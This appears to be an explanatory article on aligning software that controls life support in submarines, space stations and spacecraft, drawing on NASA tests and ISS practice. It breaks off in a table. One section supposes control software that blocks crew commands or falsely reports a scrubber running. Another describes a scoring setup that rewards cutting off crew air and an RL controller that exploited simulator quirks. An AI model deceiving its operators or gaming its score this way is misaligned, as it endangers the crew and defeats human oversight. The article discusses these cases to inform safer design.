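# Aligning AI that controls life support in closed human habitats

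## How a sealed habitat keeps people alive, and what software can control

A closed habitat is a sealed or isolated place whose occupants depend on its machines and cannot leave at will. Examples include submarines, space stations, crewed spacecraft and Antarctic stations in winter. The life support system is the equipment that supplies oxygen, removes carbon dioxide, maintains pressure and temperature, recovers water, and detects fire or toxic gas. NASA, the US space agency, calls it the environmental control and life support system (ECLSS). Software already runs much of this equipment minute by minute, and for half a century engineers have wanted it to run more.

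Whether that is wise depends partly on whether the crew, outside controllers or the software holds authority, which is the power to make a command take effect. It also depends on alignment, which here means that the software pursues what the occupants need to survive, and accepts correction, even where its targets or instructions are incomplete. Applying either idea requires knowing how long the occupants have before a mistake kills them. That time can be calculated with fairly simple physics, and it ranges from seconds to days.

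### The machines and their controls

Oxygen comes from tanks or from splitting water with electricity, and a controller matches the supply to how much the crew breathe. NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023) describes a pressure control system that monitors both total pressure and oxygen, and adds air, nitrogen or oxygen when the cabin loses gas.

The main American carbon dioxide scrubber on the International Space Station (ISS) passes cabin air through a drying bed and then through a bed of zeolite, a porous mineral that traps the gas. Meanwhile, a second zeolite bed, heated and open to the vacuum outside, releases the carbon dioxide it trapped earlier. Valves then swap the roles of the two zeolite beds. The control logic is simple, but a valve in the wrong position can connect the cabin to space.

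Heaters and coolers control the temperature, and a cold surface controls humidity by condensing water from the air. A recovery plant cleans that water, along with urine, for drinking. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets a minimum of 2.5 litres per person per day. Fans must run almost constantly, because in weightlessness warm air does not rise and exhaled breath can pool around a sleeper's face. Smoke and gas detectors mostly just monitor the air, but an alarm can trigger changes across the whole habitat.

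Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, describes the control methods in order of sophistication. The simplest is the thermostat, which switches a heater on below a set temperature. Above it comes the proportional-integral-derivative controller, the standard device of industrial plants, which computes a correction u from the error e, the gap between the sensor reading and its target (the "set point"):

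u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The first term depends on the size of the gap, the second on how long it has lasted, and the third on how fast it is changing. Engineers tune the three weights K so that the valve neither lags nor overshoots, and none of this requires artificial intelligence.

The next step up is supervisory control, software that coordinates the separate controllers of pumps, valves and heaters and sets their targets. It might help when the crew exercises, because a person working hard gives off about seven times as much carbon dioxide as one doing ordinary tasks, by the figures in NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*. A scrubber's own controller responds only once the carbon dioxide reading rises, but supervisory software that has the crew's timetable can speed up the scrubber beforehand and check that there is enough power to do it.

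More advanced software diagnoses and plans. Fault detection, isolation and recovery means noticing that something is wrong, finding the failed part, and restoring the function. Usually a program uses a model of the plant to predict the sensor readings, compares them with the actual readings, and infers the cause of any mismatch. According to Jones, NASA dropped supervisory control from the ISS design as infeasible in the early 1990s, and in 2006 it deleted the fault-recovery requirement for the station's water system because it was difficult to implement. Jones expected any real advance to come from general progress in AI, with NASA's life support research playing a small part, and that seems more likely now than it did in 2019.

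### Four people in 100 cubic metres

Suppose four people live in a cabin of 100 cubic metres, about the volume of a small flat, and the scrubber and the oxygen supply both stop. Each person produces about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day and uses about 0.8 kg of oxygen. (The figures in NASA's briefing are 1.04 kg and 0.82 kg on a day with exercise, 0.91 kg and 0.72 kg without.)

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, converts those masses into pressures. P is pressure in pascals, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant (8.314) and T is temperature in kelvin, here 295, or 22°C. Four kilograms of carbon dioxide is about 91 moles, so each day adds

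ΔP = nRT/V = 91 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 2,230 pascals,

or about 17 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), on the scale where sea-level air is 760. The current human-system standard from NASA (2026) limits the one-hour average to 3 mmHg. Starting from clean air, the cabin gets there in a little over four hours. Starting from 2 mmHg, a more realistic level for a working spacecraft, it takes under an hour and a half.

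NASA chose the 3 mmHg limit to keep headaches rare, though, and that level of carbon dioxide is not lethal. In 1970, the crew of Apollo 13 sheltered in their lunar lander after an oxygen tank exploded. Carbon dioxide there reached 14.9 mmHg before they used plastic bags and duct tape to make filter canisters of the wrong shape fit. The example cabin would take about 21 hours to reach that level, which is long enough for people to improvise.

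Oxygen falls more slowly relative to its limits. The crew use 3.2 kg a day, or 100 moles, which lowers its pressure by about 2.5 kilopascals (kPa), or 18 mmHg. What counts for the body is oxygen pressure in the airway, where water vapour takes up 47 mmHg of the total:

inspired oxygen = (total pressure − 47) × oxygen fraction

At sea level, the oxygen pressure in inhaled air is (760 − 47) × 0.21, or about 150 mmHg. NASA's standard sets a target range of 145 to 155 mmHg and allows 127 indefinitely under medical monitoring. The cabin falls below the target range after six or seven hours and below 127 after about 32. By then carbon dioxide would be near 22 mmHg, so the scrubber is the more urgent repair.

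### A hole in the wall

A leak follows a different law. As long as the pressure inside is more than about twice the pressure outside, air leaves through a hole at the speed of sound, and the loss depends only on how much air remains. For air at room temperature the pressure obeys

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−200·A·t / V)

with the hole's area A in square metres, V in cubic metres and t in seconds. The 200 is a speed in metres per second and assumes a smooth-edged hole; a ragged one leaks more slowly. For one square centimetre in the 100 cubic metre cabin the exponent is −t/5,000. Going from 101 to 70 kPa therefore takes 5,000 × ln(101/70), about 1,830 seconds, or half an hour.

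Seventy kPa is roughly the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres. NASA's standard allows total pressures down to 34.5 kPa, but only with a much higher proportion of oxygen. With ordinary air and no added oxygen, the inspired oxygen pressure falls below 127 mmHg after about 13 minutes.

Astronauts use the same law turned round. Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, give the formula for "reserve time", the minutes left until the ISS falls to 490 mmHg (65 kPa), where critical equipment stops working:

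reserve time = P · ln(490/P) / (dP/dt)

Here dP/dt is the measured rate of pressure change, a negative number. When ten minutes remain, the crew must stop looking for the leak and retreat. In the example cabin, the pressure reaches the floor in about 37 minutes, which leaves 27 for the search. The ISS had 899 cubic metres of free air in 2011, so the same hole would take about five and a half hours to lower its pressure to the floor. A larger habitat gives the crew more time, but closing hatches can reduce it. Each intact module they shut off shrinks the volume of air supplying the leak, so the pressure falls faster and they have to recalculate the reserve time.

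### Time to effect

Time to effect is the interval between a fault and irreversible harm to the people inside. A person can have the decision only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to effect.

A failed scrubber passes this test easily, even with the whole crew asleep. A one-centimetre hole passes only narrowly, so the ISS splits the work between software and crew. When a depressurisation alarm sounds, the software closes the valves that lead overboard, stops the fans so that the crew can trace the airflow, and halts the gas feeds so that they can measure the true leak rate. The crew then search for the leak hatch by hatch.

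Larger holes fail that test. Sargusingh's *Crew Survivability after a Rapid Cabin Depressurization Event* calculates that a vent 13 cm across, stuck open, would take a capsule of about 16 cubic metres down to 7 kPa in 17 seconds (the formula above gives the same figure). When the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, the loss of air incapacitated the crew before they could lower their visors. NASA's *Decompression Incidents Launch, Entry & Abort (LEA) Suits* (2021) recounts that in 1971 the charges separating the modules of Soyuz 11 fired all at once instead of in sequence, which opened a pressure seal too high up. The cabin emptied in about three and a half minutes, and the three cosmonauts died.

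Toxic gas can endanger people just as quickly, because a small mass is enough to poison the air. NASA wants fire monitors to measure hydrogen cyanide, a product of burning plastics, up to 50 parts per million. In 100 cubic metres of air, that concentration takes only five litres of the gas, less than six grams. The same volume of air that allowed four hours to respond to rising carbon dioxide allows almost no time here, and anyone near the source breathes far more than the average concentration. The standard's suggested sampling rates are also higher for faster hazards: every second for pressure and combustion products, every five seconds for oxygen and carbon dioxide, and every minute for temperature.

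Some emergencies happen too fast for anyone to intervene, and NASA's requirements for human control of automation don't apply to them. Software may not save the crew either. A suit that is already on and sealed helps against a 17-second breach, so people have to decide to wear suits before the flight phase in which the breach might happen.

Keeping a human in charge is also difficult because the crew's judgement can fail well before their bodies do. Lack of oxygen causes mental changes that, according to NASA, the victim sometimes cannot detect and may mistake for tiredness. Crews train in altitude chambers to learn their own symptoms and to watch for them in each other. The software's designers should therefore set the deadline for consulting a person about a leak by when that person would stop thinking clearly.

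### Exit time

If the occupants can leave before a bad controller harms them, they may lose only the habitat. Exit time is how long they need to reach a place where they can live without it. The values below are rough and assume that nothing else has gone wrong.

| Habitat | Nearest refuge | Exit time |
|---|---|---|
| Submerged submarine | An undamaged compartment | Minutes, if the boat can surface; days, if it sinks and the crew wait for rescue |
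| Orbiting station | A docked capsule, minutes away | Hours, to the ground |
| Antarctic station in winter | Another heated building | Weeks or months, until an aircraft can land |
| Mars ship | Another compartment or a suit, if the design has them | Many months |

Antarctic stations differ from the other habitats because the air outside is breathable. A ventilation fault there is a minor problem that opening a door can fix, but a heating or power failure can kill.

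In an emergency on the ISS, the crew's first priority is to keep their way out open. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) explains that crew members never close a hatch between themselves and their return vehicle, and never let a fire get between them and it. The ten-minute rule turns a comparison of exit time with time to effect into a procedure. Far from Earth, exit time is the longer of the two. NASA's Orion capsule, built for flights to the Moon, has about 2 per cent of the station's volume and no compartment that the crew can seal off, and on the way to the Moon they may be as much as six days from home. A Mars ship cannot turn round at will and its radio messages take minutes to arrive, so its crew have to repair the air supply where they are.

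### Why "off" is not a safe state

Engineers like a machine to have a safe state, a condition in which they can leave it without harm. For a saw or a factory robot, that state is off, and much thinking about how to control AI reasonably assumes that someone can turn it off.

If the controller in the example cabin loses power, the four-hour countdown starts. What happens next depends on each valve's position when the power failed. If the oxygen valve stays open and supplies twice what four people use, the cabin passes 23.5 per cent oxygen in a little over a day. Above that level, US workplace rules class air as oxygen-enriched, and materials burn more readily. Neither on nor off is always safe for the fans, because they should run to keep carbon dioxide from pooling but stop to keep smoke from spreading. When the ISS software detects smoke in the American segment, it shuts down ventilation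 and oxygen feeds until the crew or the ground restarts them. That is the right response to a fire, but it becomes a slow hazard if everyone forgets to turn the equipment back on.

The nearest thing to a safe state is to turn off the planner or the supervisor and leave the simple control loops running on their last good set points, which gives the crew hours to take over. This works only if the simple loops still exist. Jones notes that a supervisory computer may absorb the functions of the controllers beneath it, and in a habitat built that way, switching off the supervisor also switches off basic functions such as temperature control. Designers have to settle this early because the lower layer is hard to add back in flight. Hardware that needs almost no control also helps. Lithium hydroxide canisters, which absorb carbon dioxide chemically, need only air blowing through them, and the ISS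 keeps them as a backup.

### Levels of automation, authority and override

The level of automation is how much the software does on its own, from showing data to advising to acting without approval. If carbon dioxide is at 2.8 mmHg and rising, software at the lowest level displays the reading. At the next level, it suggests starting the second scrubber bed. Above that, it prepares the command and waits for approval, or announces that it will act in five minutes unless someone objects. At the highest level, it starts the bed and may or may not report it. Adjustable autonomy lets people switch between these levels during operation.

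According to NASA's standard, more automation can reduce errors and workload, but it can also leave operators with a poorer grasp of the situation and fading skills. The arithmetic above suggests matching the level of automation to the hazard, since a five-minute veto period is harmless when a scrubber fails but could kill the crew during a cyanide leak.

A program's level of automation is separate from its authority. A program may act without asking but control only one fan. If the crew have no other source of information and always follow a program's advice, that advice determines what happens.

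An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the automation is doing. An on-screen button that sends a request to the software the crew want to overrule is not a reliable override, because it works only if that software carries out the request. A hand valve does not depend on the software. Tobias and McMillan describe ISS emergency procedures that allow crews to work through a depressurisation with a mechanical pressure gauge, a watch, printed charts and a look at the physical position of the valves, in case the computers are down.

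### Four ways control can go wrong

Suppose the crew of the example cabin wake with headaches, but the software reports no problems. At least four things may have happened, and they need different remedies.

The equipment may have broken. If a fan in the scrubber has seized, for example, the scrubber cannot carry out the controller's commands even when they are correct. Spare parts and a second scrubber solve this.

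The measurement may also be wrong. A sensor may have drifted, or it may sit in clean air while carbon dioxide collects in the sleeping quarters. NASA mentions local build-ups that fixed sensors miss as one possible reason why astronauts report symptoms at low readings. In these cases the controller is responding correctly to false information, and a second, independent sensor will reveal the problem.

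A wrongly specified goal is harder to spot because every part works. Suppose the designers told the pressure controller to hold 101 kPa and let it use nitrogen. As the crew use up oxygen and the scrubber removes the carbon dioxide they exhale, the controller adds nitrogen to replace the lost gas. The gauge reads 101 kPa throughout, but after about 32 hours the inspired oxygen falls below 127 mmHg. Real systems avoid this because their designers thought to monitor oxygen separately. In a leak, a controller with the same goal hides the problem by holding the pressure steady, and it empties the tanks. The remedy is to correct the goal. Aligned software would accept the correction or, better, recognize that nobody meant for it to hold the right pressure while the crew suffocated.

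Finally, the software may resist or deceive the crew. It might block or reverse their commands, or report that a scrubber is running after shutting it down. Only software that plans around people's likely reactions could do this, so a thermostat could not. Even without malice, a program with the nitrogen goal would have a reason to hide what it was doing if it could foresee that the crew would change its settings.

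These four can look identical from inside the cabin for quite a while. A handheld gas meter can distinguish some of them because it shows whether the air is bad, regardless of what the screen reports. To tell a drifting sensor from a false report, the crew need to read the sensor directly, without going through the software. The software's own logs and explanations are good evidence of whether a fan has seized, but they are nearly worthless for determining whether the software is deceiving the crew.

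## NASA's chamber tests of automated air and water systems, 1997 to 2002

In the autumn of 1997, four people spent 91 days sealed in a chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston while software managed part of their air supply. NASA had dropped this kind of supervisory control from the space station's design a few years earlier. The same engineers then used similar software to run a water recovery plant until April 2002. Both tests went well by the engineers' own measures, and their papers openly describe what broke.

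### Air for four people and a wheat crop

The crew of two men and two women lived in one chamber, and wheat grew in another. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that the wheat made enough oxygen for one person, while conventional chemical equipment supplied the other three. Every four days an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste, and the wheat absorbed the carbon dioxide this produced. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the two chambers, an airlock and several pressurised tanks.

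*Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* (Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 1998) lists competing uses for the oxygen that plants produce, including breathing, burning waste, and supplying the plants' roots and the bacteria that clean the water. An incinerator consumes oxygen much faster than people do, so a habitat has to save some up before each burn. One way is to lower the oxygen target in the living quarters slightly. In the 100 cubic metre cabin from the previous section, lowering it by half a percentage point would free about 0.66 kg, most of a day's supply for one person. Even within the safe range, choosing the target means deciding how much oxygen the crew give up for the incinerator, which a simple control loop cannot do.

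The wheat's oxygen output varies by a factor of two over a life of about 90 days, so the test team planted four batches, 16 to 24 days apart, to even out the supply. New seedlings germinated in the airlock, which also held the incinerator's exhaust. The exhaust is hazardous to young plants, so the software had to schedule use of the airlock.

### Planner, sequencer and skill manager

The engineers used a three-tier architecture called 3T, which they had developed for robots. All three tiers run at once, and the higher ones work more slowly and in broader terms.

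The planner took goals from people, such as burning the waste every four days, and worked out which tasks to do and when. Its core was a military program called the Adversarial Planner, which the team chose because it could quickly repair a plan that had gone wrong. They did not use its ability to model an enemy's plans.

The sequencer receives each task when it is due. It has a library of procedures, each with alternative methods for different conditions, and it breaks the task into single actions that suit the current state of the equipment. The skill manager carries out those actions. It runs the control loops that operate pumps and valves, and it reads the sensors.

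The skill manager's readings then update the sequencer's record of the equipment, and the sequencer's results update the planner's record of the plan. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) calls the principle behind this "cognizant failure", meaning that each tier must detect its own failures. If a control loop cannot reach or hold its target, the sequencer tries other methods, and if none works, it puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then look for a different plan.

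All of this works with procedures that people wrote beforehand. Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998) explained in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* that the software was to handle normal operation and the faults its designers expected, while people would deal with anything exceptional or new.

### One waste burn, from plan to valve

*Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2000) describes a four-day cycle in the 1997 test. For two days the wheat's oxygen went to the crew, and for one day it went into a tank for the burn. On the remaining day the system passed the exhaust over the wheat to remove the carbon dioxide.

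When the storage day arrives, the planner puts the matching procedure on the sequencer's agenda. One step might be to turn a valve so that oxygen flows to the tank. Code that the engineers published for the later water system shows how such a step works. The procedure checks the valve's position, and if it is already correct, the step counts as done. Otherwise the procedure activates the skill that turns the valve, and the step succeeds only if the position sensors confirm the move within a set time. If the valve sticks, the sequencer might route the oxygen to another tank, and if there is no other tank, the planner might delay the burn.

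Engineers still took part in every burn. The incinerator's own software was off between burns, so they started it by hand and reconfigured its data links. The planner also relied on people for some measurements. At one step, the plan could not continue until an engineer entered the result of a gas contamination test, which determined whether the system used the gas or vented it. Requiring an answer gives people firmer control than a five-minute veto period, which someone busy or asleep can miss, but it suits only tasks that can wait.

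### Fewer hours at the console

In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the life support console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The gas system typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each burn and three for each planting and harvest. With a burn every four days, that comes to roughly 17 to 20 hours a week, less than a fifth of the earlier hours. Burns account for more than half of the new total.

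Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) report in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that the software ran for 73 days. They add that ground staff were present 24 hours a day throughout the test, and that the crew spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair. Much of the other equipment had no such automation. The software therefore saved only console time, and only for one system.

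The crew's lives did not depend much on the software either, because it handled about a quarter of their oxygen and they could have walked out of the Houston chamber in minutes. If the example cabin lost one person's share of its oxygen supply, the inspired oxygen pressure would take about five days to fall below 127 mmHg. The 1997 test is good evidence that software can do the routine work, but it provides little evidence about whether software should have final authority over anyone's air.

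### A water plant that ran overnight

The water test went further in one respect, because the engineers went home and left the system running unattended, though no sealed crew depended on the water. The plant cleaned urine, shower water and washing water from volunteers in four stages. Bacteria removed ammonia and organic matter, a membrane removed salts, an evaporator recovered water from the leftover brine, and filters and ultraviolet lamps completed the treatment. The software handled more than 200 sensors and actuators.

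Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery's *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (2003) reports that the software operated autonomously for 16 months, whereas Schreckenghost and colleagues report autonomous operation for 98.75 per cent of a 12-month test. The two periods are counted from different dates. All four stages started together in January 2001, but the filters lasted so much longer than expected that the team cut them to a third of their size and restarted the test in March. The last filter wore out on 25 December, and the plant then ran until mid-April 2002 for a university's study of antibiotics. The run lasted nearly 16 months from the January start and about 12 from the spring restart.

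The percentage seems to cover neither period. It represents 6,684 hours out of a total of 6,768 (282 days).

It also leaves out how long each interruption lasted. For life support, the longest single outage matters more than the total. The 84 lost hours would have been harmless as 84 separate one-hour outages, but the plant's bacteria died after five or six hours without circulating water, and the example cabin reaches NASA's carbon dioxide limit in about four hours.

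In the spring of 2000, when only the first two stages were running, a failing power supply made the control computers reset, which set the pump speeds to zero. When this happened after the last check at about 11 pm, staff found the bacteria dead in the morning, and the first new colony took two weeks to establish. After more resets, the water team took the equipment "off controls" and ran it by hand, because they judged the pumps less likely to fail than the software controlling them. Even with a new power supply, they waited two weeks before reconnecting the software. They ended the round-the-clock shifts only after the software had detected a real fault, a broken pump.

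A different failure is more instructive for designing a fallback. About every six weeks, a corrupted data packet stopped the sequencer. Unread messages piled up, and after about an hour the message server crashed, which crashed the skill managers too. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and then forced air into the filters. In another, the membrane stage drained the vessel that fed it and sucked in air at high pressure, which ruined the membranes.

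The system can tolerate losing the supervisor only if the simple control loops keep running, and here they had also stopped. Even with an old target, a working loop slows the pump as the tank empties, but without the loops each pump kept running at a fixed speed.

Soon after the March restart, the engineers added a watchdog timer to each skill manager to prevent further damage from network faults. If a skill manager received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its own stage into a protected state, which for the evaporator meant turning off the heaters and a pump. Each stage could then shut down safely whatever had happened to the tiers above it, and network faults did no further damage.

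### Work that stayed with people

The sensors drifted, and someone had to notice and recalibrate them. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, complained that even this routine job meant stopping the software, changing numbers by hand and restarting it. In the water plant, the interruption lasted only seconds and affected one stage, but it was still hard to tell when a sensor needed attention.

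Living things caused most of the surprises. In the 1997 test, some of the wheat died after nutrients leached away, so people planted extra crops and adjusted the nutrient balance by hand. In the water plant, the bacteria grew until they clogged their tubes. Staff cleared each tube by turning up its airflow for several minutes, and eventually came in at night and at weekends to do this.

About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the bacteria asked for automation. The control team wrote a scheduler that checked the pressure in every tube once an hour, ranked the tubes by pressure and time since the last cleaning, and cleared one. Bonasso and colleagues regard this as their best result and believe the bacteria would not have lasted the second half of the test without it. Towards the end, a few tubes still became so clogged that staff had to help clear them by hand again.

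The team also had to replace almost every computer during the test. All the software they had written leaked memory, a fault that shows up only after weeks of running. On a long voyage, the crew would have to repair the controller as well as the equipment it controls.

### Taking back part of the control

The engineers gave the control software adjustable autonomy, so people could take over one part of the system without shutting down the rest. An engineer could suspend anything from a single procedure to a whole subsystem. A person could also choose the strategy in place of the planner, or put the steps in order in place of the sequencer. People could change targets and alarm thresholds while the software ran.

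Monitoring continued under manual control, so the alarms still worked and the software had an up-to-date record of the equipment when it resumed. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso describe how a robot arm can fail without such monitoring. A person takes over, forgets to secure a fastener, and hands control back to the robot, whose program proceeds as if the fastener were secure.

When staff at the water plant cleared the bacteria's tubes by hand, the pressure often fell low enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. To suspend this protection only partially, the engineers added an on-screen control that disabled the shutdown but kept the warning. A timer switched the shutdown back on after 20 minutes in case staff forgot to do so. If the work takes longer than that, however, the software may stop the pumps while someone is still working on them.

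The software injected carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber to help the crop grow, which was appropriate when the chamber was empty but potentially dangerous when someone was inside harvesting. The planner therefore notified the sequencer when people were in the chamber, and the sequencer suspended both carbon dioxide injection and oxygen removal. A controller given only a target for the crop would have kept injecting the gas. This safeguard still depends on the planner having correct information about where people are, so it could fail during an unscheduled visit.

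According to Dorais and colleagues, the gas software did not overwrite human commands while manual control was active, but those commands still went through the software. This was a cooperative override by the previous section's standard, adequate for software that works and has no reason to resist. The water team had a stronger override in 2000, because they could run the pumps without the control system, which they had stopped trusting.

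### The designers' doubts

Schreckenghost and colleagues noted that when automation works well, people rarely have to intervene, so they may become less aware of what the system is doing and, for lack of practice, may lose the skill to deal with a fault. Later laboratory experiments tried to measure both effects. During the NASA tests, control engineers kept track of the system by checking it three or four times a day, and the team argued for displays that summarise events since the last check.

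However, summaries can omit short events. The plant's log recorded data every five minutes, so it often did not capture membrane cleanings, which took at most four minutes. The engineer who needed to count the cleanings had to ask for a special marker.

Although the control engineers had written the water plant's software, they needed about six months with the plant before they could readily tell a software fault from a hardware fault. A crew that inherits a more reliable system would get less practice diagnosing faults.

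Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian made a different criticism, that hand-written control worked only in situations that programmers had coded for and failed in others until they fixed it. As a remedy, they proposed machine learning, within limits set by engineers and in a form that people could inspect and instruct.

Their first experiments used a deliberately simple simulation, which shows how easily a goal can go wrong. The controller had a fixed amount of energy to share between air, water and food, and was scored on mission length, the amount of science done, or a mixture of the two. The mission ended if the crew's clean air fell below a quarter of a unit per person for more than three simulated hours. A controller scored only on mission length would lose nothing by cutting off the air for three hours at a time to save energy. A real habitat would not use those rules, but any learning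 system needs a score, and the crew's comfort and safety have to be part of that score or of the limits on the system.

According to the same paper, one of the biggest open questions is how a crew can safely interact with a control system on which their lives depend. Its authors hoped to study this in BIO-Plex, a five-chamber complex in Houston where NASA planned crewed tests of up to 425 days with no ground staff watching. Jones recounts that in the following years NASA's priorities shifted from system-wide control towards more reliable subsystems.

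### CASE, a simulated base

Bonasso returned to the idea with CASE, a "cognitive architecture for space exploration" (Bonasso, Hart and colleagues, 2018). It has a layered design much like 3T, with a planner above a library of procedures. The team added a shared database of facts about the base, a program that restarts failed software, and a system for talking with the crew in ordinary English. They tested CASE on a simulated planetary base with six crew members, robots, rovers and life support.

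In the demonstration, a user chooses the tasks and who will do them, and the software produces a timeline. For example, one crew member is assigned to power the carbon dioxide scrubber, and another must activate it because no one else is qualified. The plan doesn't run until the user starts it. The software then carries it out to the end, pausing for steps a person must do by hand.

Choi (2018) reported in *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* that CASE managed the simulated base for about four hours. HAL 9000 is the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To avoid anything similar, CASE shares its plans with people and gets their consent before acting. Bonasso told Choi that his colleagues were not worried about losing control of CASE, because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do."

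That is a fair answer to the fear of a rebellious computer, at least for hand-written software, but it does not help with a badly chosen goal. The crew in the previous section's nitrogen example might well have consented to a plan to "hold cabin pressure at 101 kPa".

Consent is even harder to get when a plan fails partway and the software has to make a new one. In 2000, Schreckenghost and colleagues recommended that people take part whenever a new plan changes the goals or constraints, but acknowledged that people may not have time to help in an emergency.

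Four hours is also too short to reveal the slow faults that troubled the water plant. If CASE's planner crashed, the software could restart it, but the new copy had no record of its progress. It would start the plan again and try to activate life support that was already running, which would fail and cause the whole plan to fail. The water plant's software had saved its state every 30 seconds, but Bonasso and colleagues listed this as future work for CASE.

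## The International Space Station's life support and its false alarms

The International Space Station has kept crews alive since 2000 without a planner like CASE, which looked after a simulated crew for about four hours. Each of the station's life support machines has a fairly simple controller, and flight controllers in Houston do much of the coordination between machines. Software acts across the whole station only in an emergency, and most of those emergencies have been false alarms.

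### Planned, then dropped

NASA had planned a more ambitious system. Jones recounts that a 1982 planning paper for a future station called automation "a necessity" because a recycling system has so many interacting parts. Between 1989 and 1991, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Boeing worked on life support software for Space Station Freedom. NASA scaled down Freedom's design in 1991, and the ISS inherited its life support. The software would have included a supervisory program, distributed across the station's computers, to manage the flow of carbon dioxide and water between machines. It would also have used a cause-and-effect model of each machine to trace faults, even when some sensors were missing or broken.

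The project's researchers doubted that complete automation was feasible, because it would have meant adjusting the basic processes as well as how people controlled them. Freedom's designers planned controls that were "basically open loop". These mostly followed a timetable without correcting for the results, while people watched the readings.

NASA gave up supervisory control for the ISS soon afterwards, expecting to add it in a later upgrade. Even a modest part of that upgrade proved too hard. The fault-recovery requirement for the water system was written into its specification in December 2004 and dropped in January 2006.

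Research continued anyway, and besides the Houston chamber tests, Jones lists controllers modelled on economic markets and others that a genetic algorithm evolved from random starting points. In 2004, Klein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes, to train a controller on a simulated habitat. It outperformed an expert-designed controller, partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation. Some of those may be real properties of a habitat and others quirks of the simulator, and finding out which with a crew aboard could be dangerous. NASA's 2010 and 2015 life support roadmaps did not include automation.

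### Why NASA kept the controllers simple

Jones explains this by comparing the station's life support with cars. About a billion cars are on the road, and manufacturers have had decades of new models in which to improve their electronics. NASA has one operating life support system of this type, which is hard to reach, has high failure rates, and takes considerable human effort even in normal operation. Jones thinks that in those circumstances, better recycling and more reliable parts matter much more than advanced control.

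Jones's history summarises a stronger argument from 2003, in which Boulanger and Jones held that simple, reliable controllers and schedules are adequate for life support, and that advanced methods add complexity without clearly making the system more reliable. Software crashes ruined equipment at the Houston water plant, which gives their argument some support. But the plant's tube-cleaning program also kept the bacteria alive, so complexity can be worthwhile when it takes over a job that people keep failing to do.

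Jones adds a point about buffers, meaning stores that absorb a mismatch between supply and demand. In a 1966 test with people in a closed chamber, the chamber's own air was the buffer. It held enough oxygen, and could take up enough carbon dioxide and moisture, that nobody had to control the machines closely. The ISS benefits in the same way. If all its scrubbers stop, the time t for carbon dioxide to rise by a pressure ΔP is

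t = V·ΔP / (N·r·R·T)

where N is the number of people and r is what each exhales, about 23 moles a day. With seven people in 899 cubic metres, a rise from 2 to 3 mmHg takes a little over seven hours, compared with less than an hour and a half in the example cabin. The station would need about four days to reach the level that Apollo 13's crew endured. With that much time, a person in Houston can do what the supervisory software would have done.

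### The case for coordination

Buffers are heavy, and the purpose of recycling is to save weight. Kortenkamp and colleagues assumed that long missions would run with "small margins and minimal buffers", and argued that this makes complex control unavoidable. Jones agrees that more complete recycling and smaller stores would require more capable control, so they disagree mostly about when habitats will have to operate with such small margins and buffers.

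The station's machines already depend on one another, even though they have separate controllers. Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025) trace these connections in *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*. In the Node 3 module, the carbon dioxide scrubber gets its cool, dry air from a single air conditioner, so if the air conditioner fails, someone must shut down the scrubber too. A worn heat exchanger can also let water splash into the ducts and shorten the life of the scrubber's drying bed.

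Oxygen production shows how the quantities interlock. The oxygen generator splits water into oxygen and hydrogen. A further machine, the Sabatier reactor, can combine that hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the scrubber to make water again:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Four people need about 3.3 kg of oxygen a day. The oxygen generator uses 3.7 kg of water to make it and releases about 205 moles of hydrogen. A reactor combines this hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make water. It needs four molecules of hydrogen for each one of carbon dioxide, so it can use only 51 of the 95 or so moles of carbon dioxide that the crew exhale. It returns about 1.85 kg of water, half of what the generator used. If the carbon dioxide scrubber stops, the reactor has nothing to combine with the hydrogen, so the generator vents it into space and the water tanks lose an extra 1.85 kg a day.

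A supervisor that understood this chain would notice the connection at once, while a person watching tank levels would take a day or two. That is soon enough while the tanks are large and cargo ships keep arriving. So the connection supports Kortenkamp's argument as it applies to a future ship with small tanks, but does little to show that NASA was wrong about the ISS.

Current practice remains conservative. According to Chen, Reuland and colleagues, the station can inject oxygen automatically using readings from its air analyser, but ground controllers typically manage this themselves. *International Space Station as a Testbed* (Brown, Toon and colleagues, 2026) summarises NASA's present programme as a search for life support with "proven performance and reliability", and mentions hardware and its integration but no new control software. *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status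 for 2025* (Brown and Smith) gives a reason to move some testing to the ground. The ISS has the only integrated recycling system in space, and NASA cannot practically use it to explore how the equipment fails while a crew depends on it for air. Anyone who wants to test a new supervisor faces the same obstacle.

### What the station does in an emergency

Emergencies leave flight controllers in Houston less time to respond, so NASA programmed the station's software to take the first steps in a pressure loss, a fire or one kind of toxic leak.

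| Emergency | Software | Crew | Mission control |
|---|---|---|---|
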